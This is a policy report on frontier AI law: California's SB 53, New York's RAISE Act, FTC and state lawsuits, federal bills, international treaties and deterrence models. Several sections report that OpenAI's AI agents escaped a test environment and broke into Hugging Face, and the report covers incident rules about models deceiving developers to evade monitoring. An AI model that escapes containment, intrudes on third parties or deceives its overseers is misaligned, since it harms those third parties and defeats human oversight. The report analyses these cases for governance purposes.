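Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Four kinds of event count:

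- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

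When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California concluded that the intrusion did not meet this threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The first three categories require actual harm. The fourth comes closest, but escaping from a test environment does not clearly count as deceiving the developer. This gap is serious because an intrusion that injures nobody can still show that a company cannot contain its models, and officials would want to know that before another intrusion occurs.

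SB 53 is better than the EU AI Act at covering risks from internal use. The EU's duties begin when a company puts a model on the market, whereas a Californian framework must address risks from using a model internally, including the risk that it gets around oversight. However, SB 53's definition of an incident covered less than the rest of the law.

OpenAI asked California on 21 August to close the gap. It wanted developers to strengthen security throughout development and to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. According to The Next Web, OpenAI was the first major laboratory to call for changes to the law, which it had not supported until Newsom signed it. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) thought the request might also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors. Both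 motives are possible, and the proposal would be good even if OpenAI gained from it.

No official routinely inspects developers under SB 53, so the state depends heavily on insiders. The law bars developers from retaliating against employees who work on the risk of critical incidents and who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it, and share the reports with directors every quarter. If an employee sues and shows that whistleblowing contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Employees whose jobs do not involve safety incidents do not get these new protections, but they can still use California's general whistleblower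 law.

The public will learn less than officials will, because the incident reports are exempt from public-records requests and the Office will publish only an anonymised yearly summary, starting in January 2027.

California may add outside checks later. In the summer of 2026 its legislature passed SB 813, which would require the state to certify independent organisations to test frontier models by January 2028. Independence is difficult when a tester cannot afford access to a model and needs the developer to provide it free. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident used about $400,000 worth of access to an OpenAI model, which OpenAI provided free.

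### New York's version

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, after agreeing with legislators to change it. In a memorandum, she complained that the act would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) describes her proposal as a complete rewrite, which legislators then strengthened somewhat. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026.

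The final Act largely follows California's. Large developers must publish a framework and adhere to it, so the incentive to write vaguely is the same. The main differences are in enforcement:

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
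| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Who can sue for penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Power to make further rules | Narrow | Broad, held by the Department of Financial Services |
| New whistleblower protection | Yes | No |

Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* describes these penalties and adds that private citizens cannot sue under the Act. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that earlier drafts included higher fines, outside audits and whistleblower protections.

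New York requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours of discovering it, while California normally allows 15 days. The shorter deadline is useful if an attack is still under way. But New York largely adopted California's language, so its law may well share California's gap in covering incidents that hurt nobody.

New York's RAISE Act, which is not yet in force, gives oversight of large developers to an office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator. The department's power to make rules could matter more than the deadline. It might use that power to specify what counts as a usable threshold, for example by requiring a named test and a score, which would address the vagueness problem without a new statute.

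### How consumer law reaches a voluntary promise

A company can be liable for misleading people with a safety promise, even if the promise was voluntary. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Under its long-standing test, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions.

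Suppose a developer states on its website that staff watch every test of its models' hacking abilities, and a hospital chooses its product partly for that reason. The company actually runs the tests overnight with nobody on duty. No law required the monitoring, so the FTC's case would rest on the company having told customers something untrue. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind, but it can obtain an order that governs the company's future conduct. Such an order can make a voluntary promise binding, because the company can be fined for breaking the order.

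The FTC began investigating Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer of 2026. On 14 October it sent each company a civil subpoena more than 50 pages long. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reports that the agency asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. This combination suits a deception case, in which investigators compare what a company told the public with what it knew and did. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas on 15 October, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

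On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. People at other AI companies had received similar demands, but the agency did not name them. Anthropic told investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to its models' design (Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). The FTC has not publicly accused either company of breaking the law, but an investigation can still obtain information that a voluntary pledge would not, though the documents go to the agency, not the public.

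State officials have gone further and sued OpenAI. On the day the FTC sent its subpoenas, a group of state attorneys general accused the company of misleading users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. Florida's separate suit asks a court to make OpenAI comply with the state's law on deceptive practices and to declare the company's marketing and sale of ChatGPT a public nuisance (EPIC).

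California's case is closer to the risks of frontier models. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August, subpoenaed OpenAI in late September and sued on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws on its first page, not SB 53. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, but that in the weeks before the attack it ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped the test environment. Bonta called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". OpenAI responded that it had improved safety since the summer, as Wells (2026) reported in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*.

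The claim that OpenAI misled people depends on what it told them, while the nuisance claim depends on whether its conduct endangered the public. A nuisance claim could therefore succeed against a developer that had never promised anything. The court has not ruled on either claim, and OpenAI may argue that its general assurances were true or too vague to mislead anyone.

The main limit of deception law is that, like SB 53, it exposes developers to more legal risk for specific claims than for vague ones. Regulators can prove that "a human monitors every test" is false, but they can hardly disprove "we take safety seriously." A company that publishes nothing faces even less risk. If regulators bring cases mainly against developers that explain their safety practices, others may learn to say less. SB 53 partly corrects this by requiring large developers to publish something, so the two kinds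 of law probably work better together than either would alone.

Consumer law also gives officials a lot of discretion. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, co-chairs the President's task force on AI, which set the deadlines for the White House accord. Anthropic warned investors that it would probably remain under disproportionate government scrutiny, and Curi wrote that the focus on its executives appeared to confirm this. Two serious intrusions are enough to justify investigating both companies, but a statute with defined duties would make it easier to tell whether an agency was enforcing a rule or singling out a company it disliked.

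### What three federal proposals would let government stop

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act lets a regulator block a model simply because it is dangerous. Three proposals in Congress would. Each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and a system for evaluating advanced models, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*. They differ in when the government could step in:

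| Proposal | What the government could stop | Who would test the models |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised by Representative Lori Trahan | A dangerous model, but with no binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organisations |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | The release of any advanced model that the regulator has not approved | Independent verification organisations |
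| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | The release of a model that seems unacceptably dangerous, and growth in capabilities beyond set limits | Government evaluators inside the companies |

The two bills differ most in practice when nobody is sure whether a model is dangerous. Under the MONITOR Act, this uncertainty would delay release because the developer would have to wait for approval. The FRONTIER Act would tend to favour release in such cases, because the government would have to decide that a model was dangerous without a binding standard to measure it against.

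Requiring approval only before release would not have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion, because OpenAI had not released the more powerful of the two models. The draft SAFE AI Act comes closer to addressing this because its evaluators would also test models before internal use. But the agents escaped during a test, so having government staff run the tests would help only if they contained the agents better than OpenAI did. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, which would have given Hugging Face a clearer legal claim and OpenAI a stronger reason to monitor the test.

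The SAFE AI Act would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, make a company set and keep to limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, or on the resources that go into them. CAISI could also require a certain level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would allow it to ban fully automated AI research. If CAISI accepted a limit under which each new model could use at most twice the computing power of the last, for example, a developer could not use ten times as much, even if every safety test had gone well.

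A limit on computing power would be fairly easy to check, but a company that found more efficient methods could stay within it while its models improved very quickly. A limit on capabilities would be much harder to check, as Anthropic found when it tried to define a doubling in the rate of progress.

The draft's most obvious problem is that most of its measures would take 18 months to start, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once. Critics of licensing worry instead that approvals would hold back useful models and favour large companies that can afford to wait. President Trump's June order on testing ruled out compulsory licensing for similar reasons.

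None of the three proposals is close to becoming law, and only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress begins in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

### Should federal law override the states?

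Congress can pass a law that displaces state laws on the same subject, which lawyers call pre-emption. A federal law can allow states to set stricter rules (a floor) or prohibit them from doing so (a ceiling), and the dispute over pre-emption is mostly about ceilings.

The Trump administration's executive order of 11 December 2025 called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of "50 discordant State ones" and directed federal agencies to challenge state laws that obstruct it (Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025)). An executive order cannot repeal state laws by itself, so the administration needs a court or Congress to override them.

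There is a good case for uniform rules. A frontier model is the same product in every state, and a developer that discovers an intrusion should be fixing it rather than comparing reporting deadlines. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* describes New York's 72-hour reporting deadline as part of "another unique state standard". The federal government also has intelligence agencies and weapons scientists that no state can match, which matters for judging biological or cyber risks. And voters in Ohio have no say over California's laws for the companies whose models they use. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expect California's choices in carrying out SB 53 to affect AI governance across the country and abroad.

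Only California, New York and Illinois had enacted laws to oversee frontier AI by October 2026, and all three concentrate on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). The patchwork of state laws is therefore smaller than the term suggests. New York rewrote its Act largely to match California's SB 53. SB 53 also allows California to accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal rule on incident reporting, so a developer could file one report instead of two if the federal government adopted such a rule.

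Opponents of overriding state laws also point out that Congress has not produced a national law to replace them. If Congress had displaced the state laws in 2025 without replacing them, large developers would now have no legal duty in the United States to publish a framework for catastrophic risks. When Hochul signed the RAISE Act, she wrote that the federal government "doesn't care about protecting you from the harms of AI". States can also try different rules before Congress commits the whole country to one set. California has already found that its definition of an incident was too narrow, and a national law could avoid that mistake.

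OpenAI has taken a middle position it calls "reverse federalism", in which states adopt compatible protections that eventually become a national standard. Calvin thought it seemed "kinda like normal federalism". Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, criticized the wider industry more harshly, noting that some of the companies now asking for regulation had been trying to overturn most state AI laws less than a year earlier.

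Congress has moved towards a minimum national standard that states can exceed. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the original FRONTIER Act in July 2026, with Trahan among the co-sponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) summarises the bill's aim as uniform national standards "to avoid a patchwork of state regulations". Trahan's revised version, which Obernolte has not joined, would leave stronger state laws in place, as would the other two proposals. Barring states from going further would be easier to defend if the national standard were at least as strict as the state laws it replaced. The SAFE AI Act would probably meet that test, but its sponsors have not asked to override stricter state laws.

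## International treaties, in force and proposed

None of the American laws or proposals can control a developer that works abroad and never does business in the United States. A treaty can cover such developers, because each state that ratifies it accepts a legal duty to regulate what happens on its territory. The first binding treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, is not yet in force and would do little to restrain frontier developers. Researchers have drafted a far stricter treaty, but no government has adopted it. The United Nations has set up a scientific panel and a discussion forum open to every country. Britain hopes to persuade the G20 group of large economies to agree on principles in 2027.

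### The Framework Convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, requires states that join to keep AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It sets out seven principles: dignity and autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability, and safe innovation. States must also give people a way to challenge AI decisions that significantly affect their rights, and must assess and reduce the risks of AI systems. They must consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban, but each state decides for itself.

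Albania became the 21st signatory in June 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). The other signatories include the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan and the EU, but not China. A signatory must not undermine the treaty's purpose while it considers ratification, but it does not yet have to carry out the treaty's duties.

In October 2026, the Dutch government's record of the treaty, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, listed only one ratification, by the EU on 15 May. The Convention needs five to take effect, including three from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so at least three of the remaining four must come from member states such as Norway or Ukraine. The Convention would then take effect at least three months after the fifth ratification. Even if four states had ratified in October, it could not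 have taken effect before February 2027.

### Binding but hard to enforce

The Convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other private activity, which includes nearly everything a frontier developer does, states can either apply the Convention's principles and duties or take "other appropriate measures" that fit its purpose. In declarations reproduced on Overheid.nl, Norway promised to apply the principles and duties to private companies, while Ukraine chose other appropriate measures. The EU will meet its obligations mainly through the AI Act. A government that wanted to do less could plausibly argue that a voluntary code for its developers was an appropriate measure, and the treaty's effect on those developers would then depend on their voluntary commitments.

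The Convention also has wide exemptions. It does not cover national defence. States need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, although those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions. Research on systems not yet available for use is exempt too, unless the tests could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. An intelligence agency could therefore commission a powerful hacking model without having to assess its risks under the Convention.

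A Conference of the Parties, made up of representatives of the states that have joined, will monitor the Convention. Each state must report to the Conference within two years of joining and regularly after that. The Conference can discuss problems, make recommendations and help states settle disputes, but cannot inspect a company, fine a government or order anyone to withdraw a model.

Suppose a state that has joined the Convention lets its welfare office use a system that wrongly cuts off benefits to thousands of disabled people, with no way to appeal. The state has broken a legal duty. Other governments can criticise it at the Conference, and its own courts may be able to help if national law allows. If the state ignores the criticism and its courts do nothing, the Convention provides no further remedy.

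By Abbott and colleagues' criteria, the Convention will rate high on obligation once it is in force but low on precision and delegation, like the 1985 ozone convention. The ozone convention gained a strict protocol in 1987, but its negotiators already had a specific group of chemicals to restrict. The Convention is about human rights and contains no capability threshold or limit on computing power that a later protocol could tighten.

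### A draft treaty with hard limits

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), is at the other extreme and contains a full treaty text. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California, and believe that developers are not on track to make superintelligence safe before they build it. They define superintelligence as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Their treaty would stop progress towards it, possibly for decades. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already proposed a moratorium that borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons, but the MIRI draft gives more detail on how states would check on each other.

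Its central limits apply to the number of operations used in training:

| Operations | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No approval needed |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | The state reports the run in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it |
| Above 10^24 | Banned |
| Above 10^23, for further training of a model that existed before the treaty | Banned |

A developer could legally train a model with 10 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 9 × 10^23 operations by the usual estimate (six times the parameters times the tokens). Training a model with 100 billion parameters on the same text would take ten times as many operations and would be illegal, although that is still just below the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk. DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model of late 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 operations and would also have been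 illegal. Scher and colleagues deliberately set the limit below the state of the art. They compare it with the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required the naval powers to scrap dozens of warships.

The draft treaty limits computing power as a substitute for limiting what models can do, because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Computing power is easier to measure in advance. But training methods improve, and the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^24 operations today would need only about 1.2 × 10^22 in four years, and soon afterwards a developer could train it without permission. The draft therefore also bans research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train. Research on specific applications,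 such as drug discovery, would remain legal.

### How inspectors would check

Verification begins with the chips, because frontier training needs thousands of them and few companies can make them. It would work as follows:

1. Within 120 days, each state finds every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip) and moves it to a registered site, or registers the site where it already stands. The state updates the register every 90 days.
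2. Inspectors follow new chips from the factory to a registered site. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them, so there are few places to watch.
3. At each site, inspectors check what the chips are doing. They can use cameras, measure electricity use, and rerun some of the declared work to see if they get the same result. Slower network cables would let chips run existing models but make it impractical to train new ones.
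4. American and Chinese officials interview researchers who used to work on the banned topics, and place auditors in some organisations. People who report violations are entitled to protection from retaliation and to asylum abroad.

The limit of 16 chips follows from the limits on training. Sixteen H100s working at half their top speed perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. At that rate, someone with an unregistered cluster could secretly train a small model with 10^22 operations in a week, but would need two years to reach the 10^24 operations of a prohibited one. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals.

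### What would follow a violation

A state that suspects another of cheating asks for an explanation, which the accused state must provide within five days. If the answer is unsatisfactory, an Executive Council can order an inspection at 24 hours' notice. If the Council finds a violation, it can require extra monitoring, make the state give up hardware or call for sanctions.

As a last resort, the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would allow "Protective Actions", which include sabotage by hacking, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. Any member with credible evidence could take such action if it was necessary and proportionate, even against a country that had never joined, and other members would promise not to retaliate. A state could leave the treaty with a year's notice, but only if it gave up or disabled its large chip clusters. It could still be attacked if it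 later tried to build superintelligence.

These rules are far stricter than anything in the Framework Convention, but the United States and China could each block inspections of their own data centres. The Executive Council would at first have only those two members, and both must agree to an inspection. The Council would apparently also need both votes to find that either of them had broken the treaty. The draft partly makes up for this by having each country run its own intelligence operation to detect cheating. But in a serious dispute between the two, the only remedy left might be sabotage or force, and both have nuclear weapons. Smaller states would face much more ordinary enforcement.

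### Objections to the draft

The most obvious objection to the treaty is that governments will not agree to it. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not exist, but argue that leaders would find it if they understood the danger, since even a 10% chance of extinction should motivate them. They also suggest reaching the treaty in stages. The United States and China could first promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, then set up direct lines between officials and warn each other of very large training runs, and only later accept limits. This is more realistic than signing the whole text at once, but the early stages would not slow AI development.

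Technical progress makes the draft harder to carry out. It was designed for the models of 2025 and mainly controls the training of new models, leaving people free to use old ones. Scher and colleagues warned that these controls would stop being enough once AI could do much of AI research, because inspectors would then also have to monitor how people used existing models. That point may be close. In a letter quoted by Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, the UK AI Security Institute told the prime minister that companies "are now using AI to build their next models", and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. A treaty negotiated now would probably need more intrusive checks than the draft contains.

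States may hide projects from inspectors, and inspectors may steal secrets from states. Size and electricity use make a site with 100,000 chips hard to hide, but Scher and colleagues accept that clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. A few researchers working on a new method with ordinary computers would be even harder to detect. Scher and colleagues propose combining intelligence gathering with reports from whistleblowers, who may themselves fear superintelligence. To protect states' secrets, inspectors would not be allowed to take away data or storage devices, and sensitive sites such as military data centres could have more automated monitoring and fewer foreign visitors. Protecting secrets at these sites conflicts with detecting hidden projects, because a military data centre is where a rival would expect to find one.

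Critics may also fear that a system for tracking chips and researchers would help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more dangerous, because one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. They add that narrow legal powers and international oversight could limit abuse. This reply is reasonable if superintelligence is near, but it does not address the power the draft gives two governments. A university in Brazil that wanted to train a medium-sized model would need the approval of an American and a Chinese inspector. Other states could recommend amendments, but the two Council members could ignore the recommendations and amend the treaty without anyone else's consent.

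Finally, the treaty would delay the benefits of better AI. Existing models would stay in use, and the treaty's technical body could allow larger training runs for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues accept the remaining delay in order to avoid extinction. Whether the delay is justified depends mostly on how likely extinction is. Someone who puts the chance at one in ten may gladly wait decades for new treatments, while someone who puts it at one in 100,000 would probably think the delay would kill more people than it saved. No treaty text can resolve that disagreement, and states with opposite views are unlikely to agree to the same limits.

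### The UN's panel and Global Dialogue

The United Nations has taken a multi-stakeholder approach. In 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has 40 experts, who serve as individuals rather than government representatives. They review existing research and write a yearly report, which must be relevant to policy but not prescribe it. The panel cannot inspect a company or demand its data.

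The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is open to all governments and "relevant stakeholders" (United Nations, 2026). Its task is "to discuss international cooperation, share best practices and lessons learned", according to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*. It cannot adopt binding rules.

Diplomats from El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the first meeting of the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 3,000 people attended, including delegations from 163 countries, over 60 ministers and participants from more than 1,000 other organisations (CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*). The programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* allotted an hour to the panel's report after the opening ceremony, then two hours to a plenary session for governments and one hour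 to a session for the other stakeholders.

The main product was a summary by the co-chairs, which, unlike a declaration, did not commit the governments present to anything. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas where the co-chairs saw "emerging convergence". One was that AI holds great promise if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build "capacity, not access alone". Another was that gaps in computing power, data and skills still determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI. CADE also includes human rights and the protection of children among the recurring themes. This agenda is much closer to that of the New Delhi summit than to limits on frontier models.

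The Dialogue was never given the power to become a treaty, so it would be unfair to judge it as a failed one. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, regard it as a rare opportunity while other routes to cooperation are rapidly closing. In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report*, civil society groups called it a welcome beginning but also listed gaps in the discussion and recommended changes for the second meeting. The Dialogue's great strength is that countries with no frontier developer can take part, whereas under the MIRI draft they would have to follow limits set by two other countries.

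The panel may matter more than the meeting. States are unlikely to accept strict limits while they disagree about the danger, and a report by experts from many regions could narrow that disagreement. The *International AI Safety Report* already does similar work, but the panel answers to an assembly in which every country has a vote. Sceptical governments could therefore find it harder to dismiss the panel's findings as the view of a few rich states.

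### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham set out a plan that falls somewhere between these approaches. Its core principle, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), is that humans must always keep control over AI systems. Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027 and wants to use it to agree a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI.

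The Compact resembles the MIRI draft in subject, because Burnham is worried about AI that improves itself without human direction. Its form is likely to be closer to that of the UN Dialogue. The G20 has no court, inspectors or permanent staff, so governments would have to put any promise into their own laws before they could punish a company for breaking it.

Much depends on how precise the Compact is. A company whose AI agents write and test all the code for its next model could claim that a human was in control because an engineer approves a one-page summary every Friday. If the Compact instead required a named person to approve each large training run and keep a record for an outside inspector, the inspector could check whether this had happened. That requirement would not limit how capable the model became, but it would be specific enough to copy into a statute.

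Britain intends to seek international agreement before introducing its own AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight at home (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026). This may help avoid conflicting national rules, but a delay at the G20 could leave Britain with neither an international agreement nor a domestic law. A domestic law might also have shown other countries that the principles were workable.

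The timetable is tight. A Politico report summarised by the Greek news site Enikos describes American reservations, Chinese ambitions and pressure from technology companies as obstacles. *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026) notes that President Trump rejects the kind of global rules Burnham wants. Yet Burnham announced in September that Britain was building an AI defence partnership with the United States, so the American government is willing to cooperate on AI when it can choose its partners and terms.

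### Can a binding treaty include both the United States and China?

Defenders of voluntary forums often argue that only these forums can bring in both leading AI powers. If true, this would be a strong argument against waiting for a treaty. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without wider enforcement might gain a couple of years.

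No binding agreement on AI so far includes both the United States and China. The United States has signed the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI but not ratified it, and China took no part in negotiating it. Both countries endorsed the voluntary New Delhi Declaration.

The United States and China can evidently accept binding rules when they think they will gain from them. Both have ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans a whole class of weapons and lets one member request an inspection of another at short notice. Both are also parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and members of the World Trade Organization, whose agreement on intellectual property Abbott and colleagues rated high on obligation, precision and delegation. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a weaker precedent for AI than it looks, though, because chemical weapons were of limited military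 use to either country by the 1990s, while both now expect great wealth and power from AI.

Making an agreement voluntary does not guarantee that both China and the United States will join. At the AI summits, China stayed out of the Seoul Declaration and the United States refused to sign the Paris text, though neither was binding. The commitments in each text, and who proposed them, seem to have mattered as much as its legal status. A forum can also attract both countries by requiring very little of them. The G20, to which both belong, issued *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026) at a September meeting in North Carolina. It opens with productivity, competitiveness and economic growth, which are much easier to agree on than a limit on AI training.

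American policy rules out some treaties more clearly than others. In 2025, when India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for a global compact on AI, Deccan Herald noted that the United States had already rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control". The MIRI draft, with its technical body and central list of approved methods, is clearly the kind of treaty Washington opposes. A treaty that let the parties inspect each other directly might be less objectionable. The United States and the Soviet Union did this with nuclear missiles, and each side judged for itself whether the other was complying.

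A modest agreement of this kind could start without legal force. In 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The promise was narrow and had no means of verification, but it was an agreement between the two governments about AI. They could next agree to notify each other of their largest training runs, and check those notices against what their satellites and intelligence services observed. If the notices proved accurate for a year or two, both governments would have more reason to accept a binding limit. If the notices proved inaccurate, each side would find out before it had given anything up.

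## When penalties and promises change a company's conduct

The penalties in the American and European cases range from nothing to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. Even a huge maximum fine will not deter a company that expects nobody to notice the breach, and a company may keep a promise that carries no fine if breaking it would drive customers away. A simple formula shows how these factors combine, and the chemical and nuclear power industries, which have both tried to police themselves, offer evidence of how they work in practice.

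### When breaking a rule pays

Suppose a company cares only about money. It will keep a rule when

p × (F + R) ≥ g

Here p is the chance that someone detects the breach and the penalty follows, F is the penalty, R is the loss from a damaged reputation, and g is the gain from the breach.

A hypothetical developer has a turnover of $50 billion and can earn an extra $100 million by skipping a month of legally required safety tests. For now, R is zero. A fine of 3% of turnover, the EU's maximum, would be $1.5 billion. The developer will run the tests if the chance of paying that fine is at least 100 ÷ 1,500, or about 6.7%. A single penalty of $1 million, California's maximum per violation, would not deter it, because even if the penalty were certain, the developer would still come out $99 million ahead.

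Regulators can impose less than the maximum fine. If the European Commission fined the developer $150 million, a tenth of the maximum, the chance of punishment would have to reach 67% to deter the violation. Few agencies catch two out of three offenders, so a regulator that expects to impose modest fines needs many inspectors.

A small penalty can be enough to change a company's conduct if being caught also damages its reputation. If California's lawsuit also cost the developer $400 million in lost business, the developer would comply once the chance of detection reached about 25%. A voluntary commitment carries no fine, so only reputational damage can deter a breach. With a one in ten chance of detection, that damage would have to cost the company $1 billion.

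A company that breaks the law can lose more than the maximum fine for a single violation. A regulator may be able to order it to withdraw a model. If the model earned $1 billion a month, a two-month withdrawal would cost the company $2 billion, which is more than the EU's maximum fine. Small penalties can also add up. A developer that committed 150 violations could owe California $150 million, although no court has yet had to decide how to count violations.

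People in a company also have motives that differ from the company's. An engineer may refuse to skip a test because she is afraid of what the model might do. An executive whose bonus depends on this year's sales may ignore a fine that will come after he has left. Some breaches are mistakes. OpenAI had underestimated what its model could do, so it did not decide that breaking into Hugging Face was worth the consequences. A penalty can prevent such mistakes only by giving a company a reason to be more careful in general.

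### A race with and without promises

The gain from skipping a test also depends on rivals, since a delay hurts a company most when another is about to release a similar product. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, modelled this as a race between two teams. In each round, each team either takes safety precautions, which cost money and slow it down, or skips them. The teams share a small market income each round in proportion to their speed. The first team to finish wins a large prize, which the two split if they finish together. If a winner has skipped precautions, there is a set chance that a disaster will wipe out everything it earned.

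In their main example, a careful team needs 100 rounds to finish and a careless one is 1.5 times as fast. The prize is worth 10,000, the market income is 4 a round and precautions cost 1 a round. If the chance of disaster is 60%, the formulas give these average earnings per round:

| | Rival is careful | Rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| Careful team earns | 51 | 0.6 |
| Careless team earns | 61 | 31 |

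Two careful teams each earn 51 a round, which is half the prize (50) plus 2 of market income, minus 1 for precautions. A careless team racing a careful one takes the whole prize in two-thirds of the time. That comes to 150 a round, plus 2.4 of market income, but the team has only a 40% chance of keeping it. A team earns more by being careless whatever its rival does, but two careless teams earn only 31 each, 20 less than if both were careful.

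Han and colleagues then modelled a population of 100 teams that tend to copy whoever earns more. If a careless team is s times as fast as a careful one, two careful teams do better than two careless ones once the chance of disaster exceeds 1 − 1/s. But without enforcement, careful behaviour prevails only when that chance exceeds 1 − 1/(3s). When s is 1.5, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, teams race carelessly even though they would all be better off if everyone were careful, so this is where a regulator could help. Below 33%, skipping precautions counts as useful innovation in the model.

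If punishment is easy to impose and effective, slowing down every careless team also suppresses much of the racing that occurs when the chance of disaster is below 33%. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. A regulator that knew the chance of disaster could avoid it by punishing only above 33%, but nobody knows that chance early in the life of a technology.

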